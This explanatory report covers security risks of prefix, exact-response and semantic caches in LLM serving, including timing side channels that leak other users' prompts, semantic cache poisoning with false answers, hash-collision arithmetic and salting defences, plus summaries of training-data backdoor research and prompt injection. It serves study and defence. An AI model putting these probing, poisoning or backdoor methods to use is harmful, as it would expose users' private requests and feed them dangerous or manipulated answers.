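# Security Risks of Prefix and Semantic Caching in LLM Serving Systems

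## How LLM serving caches work and who shares them

A large language model (LLM) service runs a trained model on its operator's hardware and answers requests from many people at once. Much of this work is repeated, because applications put the same instructions before every user's question, chat programs resend the whole conversation with each new turn, and different people ask nearly the same thing. Serving software therefore keeps the results of earlier work in a cache and reuses them when a later request matches. This creates security risks when the two requests come from different people. The later user may notice that the answer started sooner than it would have without the cache, and so learn something about what the earlier user sent. In some designs, the later user also receives text generated for the earlier user's request, which a hostile earlier user can cause to be false. Which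 of these can happen depends on what the cache stores and its rule for matching requests.

### Tokens, prefill and the KV cache

An LLM processes text as tokens, which are often common words or fragments of rarer ones. A program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens and converts each one to a number. Wu, Ying and colleagues point out in *Cache Me, Catch You* that anyone who knows which model a service runs can obtain its tokenizer and see exactly how it will split a given text.

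The server handles a request in two stages. In prefill, the model processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Time to first token (TTFT) is the delay between sending the prompt and receiving the first token, including any time spent in a queue. Longer prompts take longer to prefill, which increases TTFT.

What makes prefill reusable is a property of attention, the operation by which a transformer (the standard LLM architecture) combines information from different tokens. At each layer the model computes three vectors for every token: a query q, a key k and a value v. The output o at position i is a weighted sum of values:

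o_i = Σ_{j ≤ i} a_ij · v_j, with weights a_ij proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the key vectors. The sum runs only over positions up to i, a restriction called the causal mask, so o_i depends only on tokens 1 to i. The next layer computes token i's keys and values from o_i, so they too depend only on tokens 1 to i, and the same holds at every layer above. Token i's keys and values therefore stay the same whatever follows it in the prompt.

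During decoding, generating each new token requires the keys and values of all the tokens before it. The server stores these in memory in the KV cache. The cache grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous requests, and according to *GraniKV* (2026), it takes up most of the fast GPU memory in production serving.

A KV cache used within one request raises no privacy question. With prefix caching, the server keeps the KV data after it answers, and when a new prompt begins with the same tokens, prefill starts where the two prompts diverge. The match must begin at the first token. *I Know What You Asked*, by Wu, Zhang and colleagues, illustrates this with a request that begins "Imagine you are an IT expert" and asks how to install Windows. A second request that differs only in its last word, Linux, can reuse everything up to that word. If a request adds "Please" to the front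 of the original sentence, it can reuse nothing, even though nearly all of its text is the same, because every later token now has different text before it.

The time saved is easy to measure. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on an NVIDIA A100 GPU with a shared prefix of 2,119 tokens. The time to first token (TTFT) was 149.6 milliseconds when the server computed the prefix and 32.8 milliseconds when it found the prefix in the cache. Caching the prefix does not change decoding time.

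### vLLM's chain of block hashes

Early serving systems reserved one continuous stretch of memory per request, usually big enough for the longest possible answer, and wasted much of it. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), the paper behind the open-source serving engine vLLM, adapted paging from operating systems to reduce this waste. It divides the KV cache into blocks that each hold the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens and can lie anywhere in memory. This raised throughput to two to four times that of existing systems through better use of memory, not by sharing prefixes between users. But uniform blocks also made it easy to reuse KV data in other requests, since the engine then needed only a reliable way to recognise a matching block.

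vLLM recognises a block by a hash, a short fixed-length number computed from a longer input. The same input always gives the same hash, and a good hash function makes it practically impossible to find two inputs that share one. Hashing a block's own tokens would not be enough, since the same 16 tokens have different keys and values after a different beginning. As vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* sets out, the engine therefore computes each block's hash from the hash of the block before it, the tokens in the block, and any extra values needed to tell blocks apart:

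h_0 = H(tokens of block 0, extras)
h_j = H(h_{j−1}, tokens of block j, extras)

Each hash depends on the one before it, back to the start, so h_j alone identifies the whole text up to the end of block j. The extras include the identity of any add-on weights (LoRA adapters) the request uses, the hashes of images, and optionally a salt that separates groups of users.

When a request arrives, the engine hashes the prompt block by block and looks up each hash in a table of cached blocks. It reuses the blocks from the start of the prompt up to the first miss, then allocates new blocks and runs prefill for the rest of the prompt. The engine caches only full blocks. It adds each one to the table as soon as it fills, so other requests can reuse it immediately, even those in the same batch. This includes blocks filled during decoding, so the cache holds the model's answers as well as users' prompts.

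This procedure never compares the texts themselves. If two different texts had the same hash, the engine would continue one user's request from the KV data of the other text, so the choice of hash function affects security. vLLM currently enables prefix caching by default, with 16-token blocks and SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function that became the default in version 0.11.

### SGLang's radix tree

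SGLang, the other widely used open-source engine, looks up cached prefixes in a radix tree instead of by hash. Each edge of the tree holds a sequence of tokens, and each path down from the root gives a prefix. *SGLang* (2023), the paper that introduced the engine, calls this method RadixAttention. The engine compares a new prompt with the tree, starting at the root and following the edges as long as the tokens match. Where they stop matching, it splits the edge, keeps the shared part above the split, and adds the rest of the prompt as a new branch below it.

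SGLang's radix cache uses one-token pages, so a match can end at any token. The current documentation still gives a page size of 1 as the default, and the cache is on unless the operator disables it.

The 2023 paper also proposed serving the waiting requests with the most cached prompt text first, which raises the hit rate. That order is now optional, and the documented default is first come, first served. Longest-match order matters for security because a user who can observe the order in which requests are served learns about the cache without timing any single answer.

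### Two prompts in both designs

NVIDIA's *Structuring Applications to Secure the KV Cache* describes a travel assistant whose fixed instructions, the system prompt, take up 30 tokens. Suppose one user asks, "Build me a vacation itinerary for Orlando in August." and another later asks, "Build me a vacation itinerary for Atlanta in June." If each word and the full stop count as one token (real tokenizers vary a little), each question adds 10 tokens, for a complete prompt of 40. The first 36 tokens of the two prompts are identical.

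For the first request, vLLM fills two blocks of 16 tokens. The remaining eight tokens go into a third block, which becomes full and enters the cache only when the answer has supplied another eight. SGLang stores the prompt and answer as a single edge below the root. The second request then meets these caches as follows:

| Tokens of the second prompt | Text | vLLM, blocks of 16 | SGLang, pages of 1 |
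|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | First part of the system prompt | Hit | Hit |
| 17–32 | Rest of the system prompt, then "Build me" | Hit | Hit |
| 33–36 | "a vacation itinerary for" | Miss | Hit |
| 37–40 | "Atlanta in June." | Miss | Miss |

vLLM reuses 32 tokens of the 40 and SGLang 36. The four tokens in the third row match perfectly well, but in vLLM they share a block with "Orlando", and the hash covers the block as a whole. In SGLang the engine splits the stored edge after "for", which leaves a common stem of 36 tokens with an Orlando branch and an Atlanta branch.

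Four tokens have little effect on speed, but they matter a good deal to someone guessing another user's prompt. With one-token pages, each correct guess lengthens the match by one token, while a 16-token block produces no hit until all 16 tokens are correct.

Prefix caching is more complicated in new hybrid models such as Qwen3.8 and Kimi K3, which keep full attention in only a minority of their layers. The other layers compress the past into a fixed-size state that the model overwrites at every token, so an earlier state cannot be recovered from a later one. *PrefixChain* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) explains that vLLM and SGLang therefore save checkpoints of the state at selected positions. When a request matches a stored prefix, the server resumes from the nearest earlier checkpoint and recomputes the tokens after it. A checkpoint takes about 75 MiB for Qwen3.8-27B, as much memory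 as the KV data of some 1,200 tokens, and 222 MiB for Kimi K3, so the server can keep only a few when memory is short. In a test on traces from a coding agent, the best existing policy recomputed 49.6% of the tokens that a perfect cache would have reused. A matched prefix can therefore be much longer than the part the server avoids recomputing.

### How long an entry survives

Memory is limited, so every cache needs a rule for removing entries. vLLM and SGLang both evict the least recently used (LRU) data first. vLLM puts blocks that no running request needs in a queue, where they remain available for reuse until the engine takes them from the front to free space. It queues a finished request's blocks in reverse order, so the end of the text is evicted before the beginning. SGLang removes leaves of its tree before their parent nodes and never evicts a node that a running request is using.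 In both engines, a system prompt shared by hundreds of requests tends to stay in memory, while the text specific to one person's question is evicted sooner.

Neither rule sets a time limit. A prompt may stay cached for hours on a quiet server, but a busy one may evict it within moments because running requests and cached data share the same memory. Some other engines do set a limit. DashInfer, for example, discards prefix entries after 300 seconds by default.

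### Multimodal and exact-response caches

Images and audio need preparation before the model can use them, such as decoding, resizing and feature extraction. A multimodal cache stores the results under a hash of the input, so the server can skip those steps when the same input arrives again.

vLLM also adds the image hash to the key of each block that contains image placeholders. A picture appears in the token sequence as a run of identical placeholder tokens, whatever it shows, and the server substitutes the real image data during prefill. Two prompts that ask the same question about different pictures can thus have exactly the same tokens. A prefix cache keyed only on tokens would treat them as one prompt, and the model would answer the question about the wrong picture. The method of hashing images therefore matters as much as the method of hashing text.

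An exact-response cache is much simpler. It stores the finished answer to a prompt and returns it when somebody sends an identical prompt. Applications and gateways (programs that sit between an application and the model) often include one. A hit skips the model, but changing a single character causes a miss, and people seldom phrase a question exactly the same way.

### Semantic caches and GPTCache's lookup

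A semantic cache returns a stored answer when a new question is close in meaning to an old one. It relies on an embedding model, which maps texts with similar meanings to nearby vectors. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity, a · b / (|a| |b|), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and falls as the angle between them grows.

The best-known implementation is the open-source library GPTCache. According to Wu, Wang and colleagues, in *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems*, most other semantic caches either build on it or are closed products that follow the same scheme. A lookup goes like this:

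1. GPTCache extracts the question from the request. One common setting takes only the last message of the conversation.
2. An embedding model turns the question into a vector.
3. A vector database returns the K stored questions whose vectors lie nearest. This search is fast but coarse.
4. A similarity evaluator scores each of these candidates against the new question. It can be a separate, slower model that compares the two texts more accurately.
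5. If the best score reaches the similarity threshold, the user receives the stored answer and the LLM does not run. Otherwise the LLM answers, and GPTCache stores the new question and answer for later use.

When a cache computes its key from the last message alone, two conversations with the same last message match, even if their earlier messages differ and their applications use different system prompts.

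GPTCache's source code sets a default similarity threshold of 0.8 and a default capacity of 1,000 entries, and it clears 200 entries at a time when the cache is full. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* models eviction as first in, first out, but the GPTCache code defaults to least recently used (LRU) and offers first in, first out as an alternative. Under LRU, a poisoned entry's eviction is delayed each time a user receives the false answer, while first in, first out removes entries in the order they were added, however often they are used.

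GPTCache's plain initialisation function gives an exact-response cache, and developers get similarity matching from a different function, according to its guide *How to better configure your cache* (2023). The guide also reports response times for four ways of asking what GitHub is. The first took 12.23 seconds because the LLM had to answer. The three paraphrases took 0.64, 0.21 and 0.24 seconds and returned the first answer word for word. In another run, with a different evaluator and a threshold of 0.75, one of the paraphrases missed the cache and took 33.38 seconds.

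Semantic cache hits can be wrong even when nobody is attacking. *InstCache* (2024) ran GPTCache with a small embedding model on English questions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and had another LLM, DeepSeek V3, judge whether each pair of matched questions called for similar answers. With the threshold at 0.9, 22.00% of queries were hits, and 29.86% of those hits were mismatches. With the threshold at 0.95, 17.68% were hits, and 33.55% of those were mismatches. Mismatches therefore fell only from about 6.6 to 5.9 per hundred queries, and the stricter threshold removed many more correct hits than wrong ones. These figures rest on one embedding model and one automated judge, and a better embedding model might do better. They are still a useful baseline for studying attacks, because they show how often the system produces false matches without an attacker.

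Some newer designs drop the fixed threshold. *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?* (2026) reports that vCache learns a separate threshold for each entry and guarantees a limit on the error rate. Eviction has had less attention. *From Exact Hits to Close Enough* (2026) lists vCache among several research systems that assume unlimited space and have no replacement policy.

Companies that run LLM applications can use the semantic caching built into AWS Bedrock, Alibaba's Higress gateway, and Microsoft Azure. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* describes all three as simplified versions of GPTCache that use one model for both the coarse search and the final score, and return the top candidate if it passes the threshold. Cache entries also expire after a time limit. Alibaba's default is ten seconds.

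### The caches side by side

Several other systems use the designs above. TensorRT-LLM from NVIDIA, Text Generation Inference (TGI) from Hugging Face and LMDeploy from the Shanghai AI Lab are serving engines like vLLM. AIBrix, which ByteDance uses, and LMCache manage KV data for such engines. LangChain, a framework for building LLM applications, includes a semantic cache that can keep its vectors in the Redis database, according to *A Generative Caching System for Large Language Models* (2025). The table draws on the taxonomies of Addagada and *Cache Me, Catch You*.

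| Cache | What it stores | How it matches | What a hit saves | Systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block prefix cache | KV data in fixed-size blocks | Equal hashes, chained from the first token | Prefill of the matching blocks | vLLM, TensorRT-LLM, TGI, LMDeploy, AIBrix, LMCache |
| Radix-tree prefix cache | KV data in a tree of token sequences | Equal tokens, followed from the root | Prefill of the matching tokens | SGLang |
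| Multimodal cache | Prepared images, audio or video | Equal hash of the input | Decoding, resizing and feature extraction | vLLM, SGLang, TensorRT-LLM |
| Exact-response cache | Finished answers | Identical prompt | The whole run of the model | GPTCache in its plain configuration, application gateways |
| Semantic cache | Finished answers, with embeddings of the questions | Similarity above a threshold | The whole run of the model | GPTCache, LangChain, AWS Bedrock, Azure, Alibaba Higress |

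A correct hit in a prefix cache changes how long the answer takes but not the answer itself, which is why vLLM's documentation calls the technique "almost a free lunch." The risk from a properly functioning prefix cache is therefore that the delay leaks information. A semantic cache routinely gives one user an answer generated for another. Its timing leak is stronger, since a hit saves seconds where a prefix hit saves milliseconds, and it also gives attackers a direct way to show text of their choosing to other users.

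### Who shares a cache

An operator can set the scope of a cache at several levels. The narrowest is a session cache, which covers a single conversation. Even this captures much of the benefit of caching in long chats, since each turn repeats all the earlier ones. A per-user cache covers all of one account's conversations. An organisation-wide cache covers everyone who works under one customer's contract, and sometimes that customer's own users. A global cache, the widest, covers all users.

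The serving engines share caches widely by default. Addagada observes that they compute keys from the tokens alone, regardless of who sent the request, so any two tenants whose requests reach the same server share its cache. vLLM's salt can limit this sharing, but the operator or the application has to supply one. GPTCache also shares by default, sending any request that names no cache to a single global one. MeanCache, a research system, instead keeps a separate semantic cache on each user's device to protect privacy.

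Operators have good reasons to prefer a wide scope, most obviously that it saves memory. By Wang and colleagues' figures for Qwen3.8-27B, a 2,000-token system prompt takes about 125 MiB of KV data, plus 75 MiB for the checkpoint needed to resume after it. One copy can serve every user of an application. Separate copies for 500 users would fill nearly 100 GiB of GPU memory that the operator could have used to serve more requests at once. The server would also have to prefill the prompt once for each user, making each user's first request slow.

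The case for sharing a cache between users is even stronger for semantic caches. *When Cache Poisoning Meets LLM Systems* notes that an individual rarely asks the same thing twice. Most hits therefore have to come from other people's questions, and a semantic cache confined to one user would be private but nearly useless.

How many people share an entry also depends on the hardware. A prefix cache in one server's memory is available only to requests that reach that server, and a large service has many servers. Operators work to remove this limit. The Gateway API Inference Extension, an open-source project that distributes requests among model servers, has a component that sends prompts with long common prefixes to the same server as far as the load allows. The project's *Prefix Cache Aware Plugin Configuration* lists it as enabled by default. This routing improves hit rates by bringing similar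 prompts together, whoever sent them, so it also makes an attacker's guess at someone else's prompt more likely to reach the server that has that prompt cached. vLLM can also move KV data to ordinary memory or to LMCache, and SGLang can write it to external storage, but both projects leave these options off by default.

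## What an attacker can gain, and how this differs from poisoning training data

An attacker who shares a cache with other people can exploit it through the service's ordinary interface. Studies of these attacks assume much the same threat model, or description of what the attacker can and cannot do. The attacker has an account, sends requests, reads the answers and times them. Addagada assumes the attacker can time responses to the millisecond but cannot access GPU memory, send requests in another tenant's name, or see another tenant's response times. The attacker also cannot access the model's weights or training data.

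*Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker because it tests a defence, but this attacker still does only what a paying customer could. The attacker may open several accounts, send many requests at once, and record the TTFT and the gaps between all the tokens of a streamed answer. The attacker may also flood the cache with unrelated requests to push out other people's entries.

*The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song, Pang et al., 2024) describes two ways an attacker and a victim can come to share a cache. In the first, both are customers of the same model provider, and the victim is a company whose product depends on a secret system prompt. In the second, both use the same application, such as a document-analysis tool, which sends all users' requests to the provider under the developer's single API key. Giving each customer a separate cache protects the victim in the first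 case but not the second, because the provider treats all of the application's users as one customer.

The studies differ more in what they assume the attacker knows, and they use the same labels for different assumptions. Knowing the embedding model helps an attacker most in poisoning a semantic cache. Wu, Wang and colleagues call an attacker who knows it "white-box" and one who does not "black-box". *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a black-box attacker knows the embedding model, and reserves "white-box" for one who also knows the LLM's internals. In *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the attacker does not know the embedding model and practises on a public one instead. "Black-box" success rates from different papers may therefore apply to attackers with quite different knowledge.

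### Reading other people's requests

The first kind of harm is a loss of confidentiality, in which the attacker learns something about what others have sent. Addagada gives the example of an application that puts requests into the form "Show transactions for account … in …", where only the account number and the month vary. Anyone who uses the application can learn this form. The attacker fills in somebody's account number, sends the request and times the first token. If it comes quickly, the text was already in the cache, so somebody has recently asked about that account.

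An attacker who checks whether the application has handled a known account number doesn't have to guess unknown text, so large blocks do little to prevent the check. Reconstructing 16 unknown tokens from a vocabulary of 152,000 would require searching about 10^83 combinations. An unknown eight-digit account number has only 10^8 possible values, and confirming a number the attacker already has takes a single request, by Addagada's count. By working through a list of known numbers, the attacker could find out which accounts the application had handled and roughly when.

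The check is harder in practice because the attacker's own request also enters the cache, so a second try will be fast whether or not the first one was. Song and colleagues' attack therefore clears the cache with batches of irrelevant requests. A hit also shows only that somebody sent the text, not who sent it, but it can still expose sensitive information, such as an account number in the text.

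Other targets are less structured. An attacker might want to know whether anyone has asked about a particular topic or uploaded a particular file, as Song and colleagues suggest. An attacker might also want a company's system prompt, which has commercial value and may help the attacker get around the safety instructions it contains. Researchers have recovered such prompts token by token in experiments under some configurations.

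### Altering what other people receive

The second harm is to integrity, because the attacker changes what somebody else receives. Wu, Wang and colleagues use the example question "Can I give aspirin to my child?" The attacker sends a request that the semantic cache will treat as equivalent to this question, but words it so that the LLM replies that a low dose is safe. The cache stores the request and reply as usual, and a parent who then asks about aspirin gets the stored reply. The advice is dangerous because aspirin can cause Reye's syndrome, a rare and serious illness, in children.

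The same method succeeded in most trials under default settings, and it could deliver advertising, defamation, links to fraudulent shops, or a false refusal to answer. An attacker can seldom predict what a given individual will ask, so the attack targets questions rather than particular people. Questions on popular topics make the best targets. The attacker can check the result by asking the target question and reading the answer.

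Sometimes the victim is a program. Wu, Ying and colleagues consider services that use an LLM to screen code or images. If the cache wrongly matches a forbidden item to a harmless one, the service may reuse the harmless item's result and let the forbidden item through without reviewing it. An agent, a program that lets an LLM plan steps and call tools, may cache its plans and tool calls. A false match can then make the agent take the wrong action. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a financial agent that placed an unwanted order.

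These attacks don't require permission to edit the cache, because every user adds entries by asking questions. The attacker has to get the cache to return the wrong entry. A semantic cache makes this possible by design because it uses approximate matching. A prefix cache matches exact text, so the attacker needs a flaw in how it computes its keys.

Wu, Ying and colleagues also list obstacles for the attacker. Frequent legitimate requests keep the correct entry for a popular prompt in the cache, so the attacker can't insert a false one. Rate limits and usage charges restrict the number of attempts. Even if the attacker succeeds in planting false text, readers still have to believe it.

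### How poisoning a model differs

"Poisoning" more often refers to an attack on training data. The attacker plants documents that teach the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how many documents this takes by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained the opening of a normal text, followed by a trigger phrase and gibberish. Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger when the training data included 250 of these documents, but not when it included only 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

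The experiment left open whether a backdoor planted this early could survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) showed in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* that it can. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on poisoned text, then put them through fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning on clean data. The backdoor made the finished agent download and run an attacker's script. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts, but it never did so on a standard set of clean prompts.

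That result took about 500,000 poisoned documents, 0.1% of the training text. With 2,500 documents and a different, rarer trigger, the rate was 1.4% in a single training run. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to a simple behaviour, producing gibberish when a trigger appears, and an attacker who wants a specific harmful action may need far more.

| | Cache poisoning | Training-time poisoning |
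|---|---|---|
| What changes | A stored entry (an answer or KV data) | The model's weights |
| Access needed | An ordinary account on a service with a shared cache | A way to get documents into the training data, for example by publishing them on the web |
| When it happens | While the service is running | Before the model's release |
| Who is affected | Users of that cache whose requests match the entry | Users of any copy of the model, when the trigger appears |
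| How long it lasts | Until the entry expires or the cache evicts it, unless the attacker renews it | As long as the model is in use, though further training may weaken it |
| How to remove it | Delete the entry or empty the cache, then repair the flaw | Retrain the model, or try to train the behaviour out |

The short life of a cache entry gives users only limited protection. To keep a poisoned entry in the cache under Alibaba's default ten-second lifetime, an attacker would have to send the poisoned request about 8,600 times a day. Wu, Wang and colleagues estimate that this would cost about $0.90 a day, assuming 1,000 tokens per request. Heavy traffic may also evict the entry before it expires, but an attacker spreading advertising or false news can do harm with only occasional cache hits.

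The two attacks differ even more in how hard they are to undo. Emptying a cache removes the false answers at once, though the system runs slower until the cache refills. The false answers can return just as quickly if the attacker still has an account and the operator has not fixed the flaw. With a poisoned model, it is hard to know when the backdoor is gone. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text weakened one of their backdoors only slowly, and Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived all of the later training.

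The attacks also differ in what triggers them. A classic backdoor requires the attacker to get a rare string into the victim's input, whereas a cache returns a poisoned entry when users ask a question they would have asked anyway. Hu and colleagues' file-path trigger reduces this difference, since it can appear in a user's own request without the attacker's help.

### Poisoned documents and injected instructions

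Many applications search a collection of documents and add the relevant passages to the prompt, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). An attacker can poison the collection by planting a false document in it. As in cache poisoning, the weights stay the same and the effect reaches other users. But the attacker typically needs to upload or modify documents, as Wu, Ying and colleagues point out, whereas anyone who can ask a question can add entries to a shared cache. The need for document access protects some collections more than others. A company's internal handbook is hard for an outsider to change, but anyone can publish a page that an application searching the open web might retrieve.

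With RAG, the LLM reads the false document alongside the user's question and any other passages, and may detect a contradiction. A semantic cache hit returns the stored response without calling the LLM, so the LLM can't check a false response before it reaches the user.

Prompt injection is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions instead of its intended ones. When users type such text into their own chat, the output normally appears only to them, so services often tolerate it rather than use strict filters that would also block many innocent requests. Wu, Wang and colleagues argue that a shared semantic cache removes the reason for this tolerance, because it can store the output of an injected prompt and serve it to other users whose own prompts would pass any filter.

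Attackers can get injected text to other people without a cache, by hiding instructions in web pages and emails that someone else's agent reads. They can also poison a cache without injection, because they write the entire request and have no earlier instructions from the victim to override. A plain request for the desired text can be enough, so a filter that looks for the usual signs of injection may not flag it.

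### Why a model audit cannot find a poisoned entry

Audits for backdoors examine the model. Some analyse only its weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a statistic, computed from the weights, that identifies a word or word fragment from the trigger. An attacker who planned for this method could defeat it. Other audits run the model and look for traces of poisoned examples it has memorised. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner of this type detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and flagged none of 13 clean models.

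Even a perfect version of either method would miss a poisoned cache entry, because the entry is stored outside the weights. A search of the training data would also miss it, because the serving software created the entry after training ended. An auditor who loads the same model on another machine starts with an empty cache and gets correct answers. This follows from where the entry is stored and needs no experiment to support it.

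Testing the live service can reveal a poisoned entry, because those requests pass through the cache. But the tester would have to ask something close to the poisoned question, on a server that holds the entry, before it disappears. If entries expire after ten seconds, an investigator who responds to a complaint an hour later may find no trace of the poisoned entry.

Operators who want to catch such entries have to examine the cache itself. They can record which answers came from it and which earlier request produced each one. They can also sample cached answers, ask the model the same questions with cache lookup turned off (GPTCache has an option for this), and compare the results. The equivalent check for a prefix cache is to recompute the KV data from the user's actual text, which loses the time the cache would have saved on each request checked.

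## What theory says about exact keys and similarity keys

A cache with exact keys reuses an entry only when two inputs are identical, and cryptographers can quantify the work needed to defeat that rule. No comparable number exists for similarity keys, which are useful because they let a cache reuse an entry for inputs that are close but not identical. That same flexibility is why the work needed to defeat them can't be quantified in the same way.

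### Collisions in a hash-keyed cache

There are far more possible texts than hashes of any fixed length, so every hash function has collisions. A hash-keyed cache is safe as long as nobody can find a collision. NIST's *Hash Functions*, a reference page from the US standards agency, distinguishes the search for any two inputs with the same hash from the search for an input that matches one particular hash. An approved function has to make both searches infeasible, although they require vastly different amounts of computation.

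Suppose a hash has n bits and behaves like a random function. An attacker trying to match one given key succeeds with probability 1/2^n at each attempt, and so needs about 2^n attempts. An attacker who will accept any collision can compare each new hash with all the earlier ones. After q attempts there are q(q − 1)/2 pairs, and the two hashes in a pair are equal with probability 1/2^n. The expected number of collisions is therefore

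E ≈ q² / 2^(n+1)

which reaches one half when q = 2^(n/2). The same arithmetic explains why two people in a group of 23 probably share a birthday.

| Hash length | Attempts to find any collision | Attempts to match a given key |
|---|---|---|
| 64 bits | 4.3 × 10^9 | 1.8 × 10^19 |
| 128 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 3.4 × 10^38 |
| 256 bits (SHA-256) | 3.4 × 10^38 | 1.2 × 10^77 |

A machine computing 10^18 hashes a second would need about ten trillion years to find one SHA-256 collision. An ordinary computer can make the 4.3 billion attempts needed to find a 64-bit hash collision in minutes or hours.

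An attacker who wants to substitute false KV data for someone else's prompt usually has to do the amount of work in the right-hand column, because the victim's text already fixes the key. Having a million cache entries to target reduces that work for SHA-256 only from 2^256 to 2^236. The easier search in the middle column is enough if the attacker can write both texts. For example, the attacker might prepare two passages with the same key, submit one, and publish the other in a document that the victim will paste into a prompt. Operators can seldom rule this out, so it is safer to plan by the middle column.

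All these figures assume that the hash function has no structure an attacker can exploit, and a long hash doesn't guarantee that. vLLM offers the 128-bit function xxHash as a faster alternative to SHA-256. In a cache of a trillion blocks, the chance of an accidental collision at 128 bits is about one in 680 trillion. But an attacker may try to construct blocks that collide, and xxHash, which is not a cryptographic hash, isn't designed to prevent this. vLLM's documentation warns that non-cryptographic hashes increase the risk of collisions, which could leak private information between tenants.

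Chaining the block hashes adds no new weakness. If two prompts have the same hash h_j for block j, then either the inputs to the hash function at that step were the same or they collided. If they were the same, the prompts have the same tokens in block j and the same previous hash h_{j−1}, and the argument repeats for the previous block. Two different prefixes can therefore share a key only if a collision occurs somewhere along the chain.

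The proof assumes that the engine's code converts each block's contents into bytes so that different contents always give different bytes, and that the key covers everything that affects the KV data, including images and adapters. If both conditions hold, only somebody who can find a hash collision can make the cache return the wrong entry. SGLang's radix tree compares the tokens themselves, so its basic lookup doesn't depend on a hash.

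Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is collision-resistant. Confidence in it comes from years of failed attacks, and AI has recently overturned similar confidence in other cryptography. In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers testing unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, but did not name any algorithm. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers from the US government's related warning that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Mozilla understands that the advance affects at least one widely used public-key system, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Confirm Internet Cryptography Weaknesses Found During AI Model Testing* (2026). Public-key systems are not hash functions, so nothing public so far undermines the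 figures for SHA-256.

### What a correct hit gives away

Collision resistance doesn't stop an attacker from sending the right text to find out whether it is in the cache. Addagada separates two things that determine how much such a probe achieves. One is the cache's design. A block prefix cache reveals how many whole blocks matched, and a radix tree how many tokens. An exact-response cache reveals whether the complete prompt is present, while a semantic cache reveals whether it holds anything close to the probe. The other is the attacker's goal, which largely determines the number of requests:

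| Goal | What the attacker already knows | Requests needed, at most | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct unknown text | Nothing | V^L, for L unknown tokens from a vocabulary of V | 16 free tokens: about 10^83 |
| Pick among candidates | A list of possible prompts | Length of the list | Which of 200 form letters somebody had translated: 200 |
| Fill a field in a template | The rest of the prompt | Number of possible values | An eight-digit account number: 10^8 |
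| Confirm one value | The prompt and the value | About 1 | Whether anyone has asked about account 12345678 |
| Check a list of values | The prompt and the list | Length of the list | Which of 5,000 customers the application has served: 5,000 |

The formula in the first row applies when an attacker can't tell a partly correct guess from an entirely wrong one. Prefix caches reveal partial matches one block at a time, so an attacker can find the first block, keep it, and go on to the next. With blocks of B tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens, a text of L tokens takes at most about (L/B) × V^B guesses. If the vocabulary has 152,000 tokens, one 16-token block has 152,000^16, or about 10^83, possible contents. With one-token blocks, the same 16 tokens take at most 16 × 152,000 guesses, or about 2.4 million.

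The figure of 10^83 treats all tokens as equally likely, but an attacker with a language model can skip the unlikely ones. If the model narrowed each token down to ten plausible choices, a block would have 10^16 possible contents, and trying them all at a thousand requests a second would still take more than 300,000 years. With only three choices per token, there would be 43 million possibilities, which would take 12 hours. Blocks of 16 tokens therefore make it impractical to reconstruct ordinary free text, but they give much less protection to stock phrases and standard forms.

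Knowing the template reduces the search further, because only the field is unknown. Addagada notes that if the attacker also knows the part of an account number that identifies the branch or issuer, the 10^8 possibilities shrink to between 10^4 and 10^6. If the tokenizer gives each digit its own token, one-token blocks let an attacker find the eight digits one after another in at most 80 requests. When a single block holds the whole number, the attacker must guess all eight at once.

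Confirming a known value takes a single request if the attacker knows the other tokens in its block. A block produces a hit only if all its tokens match, including those after the value. In the template "Show transactions for account … in …", the month may fall in the same block as the account number, and an attacker who doesn't know the month may need 12 requests instead of one. If the user typed free text after the value, the attacker may have to guess that too. Addagada's claim that the number of requests is wholly independent of block size is therefore slightly too strong.

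A value at the end of the prompt can also be harder for an attacker to confirm. In NVIDIA's travel-assistant example, "Orlando" shares a vLLM block with the first eight tokens of the answer, so an attacker would have to supply those eight tokens to confirm it. An operator can't rely on this protection because it depends on where the value falls in the prompt.

Addagada argues that success rates from different attack papers are comparable only if the attackers had the same goal and the same prior knowledge, because some goals take much more effort to achieve than others.

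### How a secret salt removes the signal

Larger blocks make some goals more expensive. A salt can make every goal in the table unreachable, because the attacker's keys no longer match anyone else's. Addagada derives a salt for each tenant from the tenant's identity and a key K that only the server knows, and puts it at the start of the chain:

s = HMAC(K, tenant's identity)
h_0 = H(s ‖ tokens of block 0)

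HMAC is a standard keyed hash that nobody can compute without K, and ‖ joins two pieces of data. Every later hash includes the one before it, so the salt changes all the keys in the chain and requires one extra HMAC per request. Two tenants who send the same prompt therefore get unrelated keys. An attacker's guess misses another tenant's entry whether it is right or wrong, so the attacker can't use the result to learn what that tenant sent. A separate root for each tenant has the same effect in a radix tree, and an exact-response cache can add the salt to its key.

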